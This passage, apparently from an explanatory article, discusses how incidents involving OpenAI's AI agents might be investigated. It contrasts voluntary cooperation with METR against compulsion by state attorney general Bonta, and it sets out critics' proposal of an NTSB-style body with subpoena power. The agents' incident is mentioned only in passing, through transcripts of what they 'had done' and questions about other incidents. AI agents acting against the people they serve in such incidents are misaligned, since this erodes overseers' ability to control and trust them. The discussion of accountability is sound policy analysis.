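OpenAI had reason to be more open with METR than with Bonta, because it wanted to understand what its agents had done and METR's investigators could help. Bonta's lawyers could use the same transcripts to win penalties and court orders, so OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to examine each page before releasing it. Inviting investigators can therefore produce better technical evidence quickly, as long as the company wants to know the answer. Compulsion is more useful for questions the company would rather not examine, such as how many other incidents there were or what its managers knew in June.

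METR's critics favoured a model based on air-accident investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board employs specialists and can issue subpoenas. American law also bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives airlines less reason to fear a frank investigation. An AI equivalent could question a company's staff and inspect its records without an invitation, while prosecutors and regulators gathered their own evidence for court.
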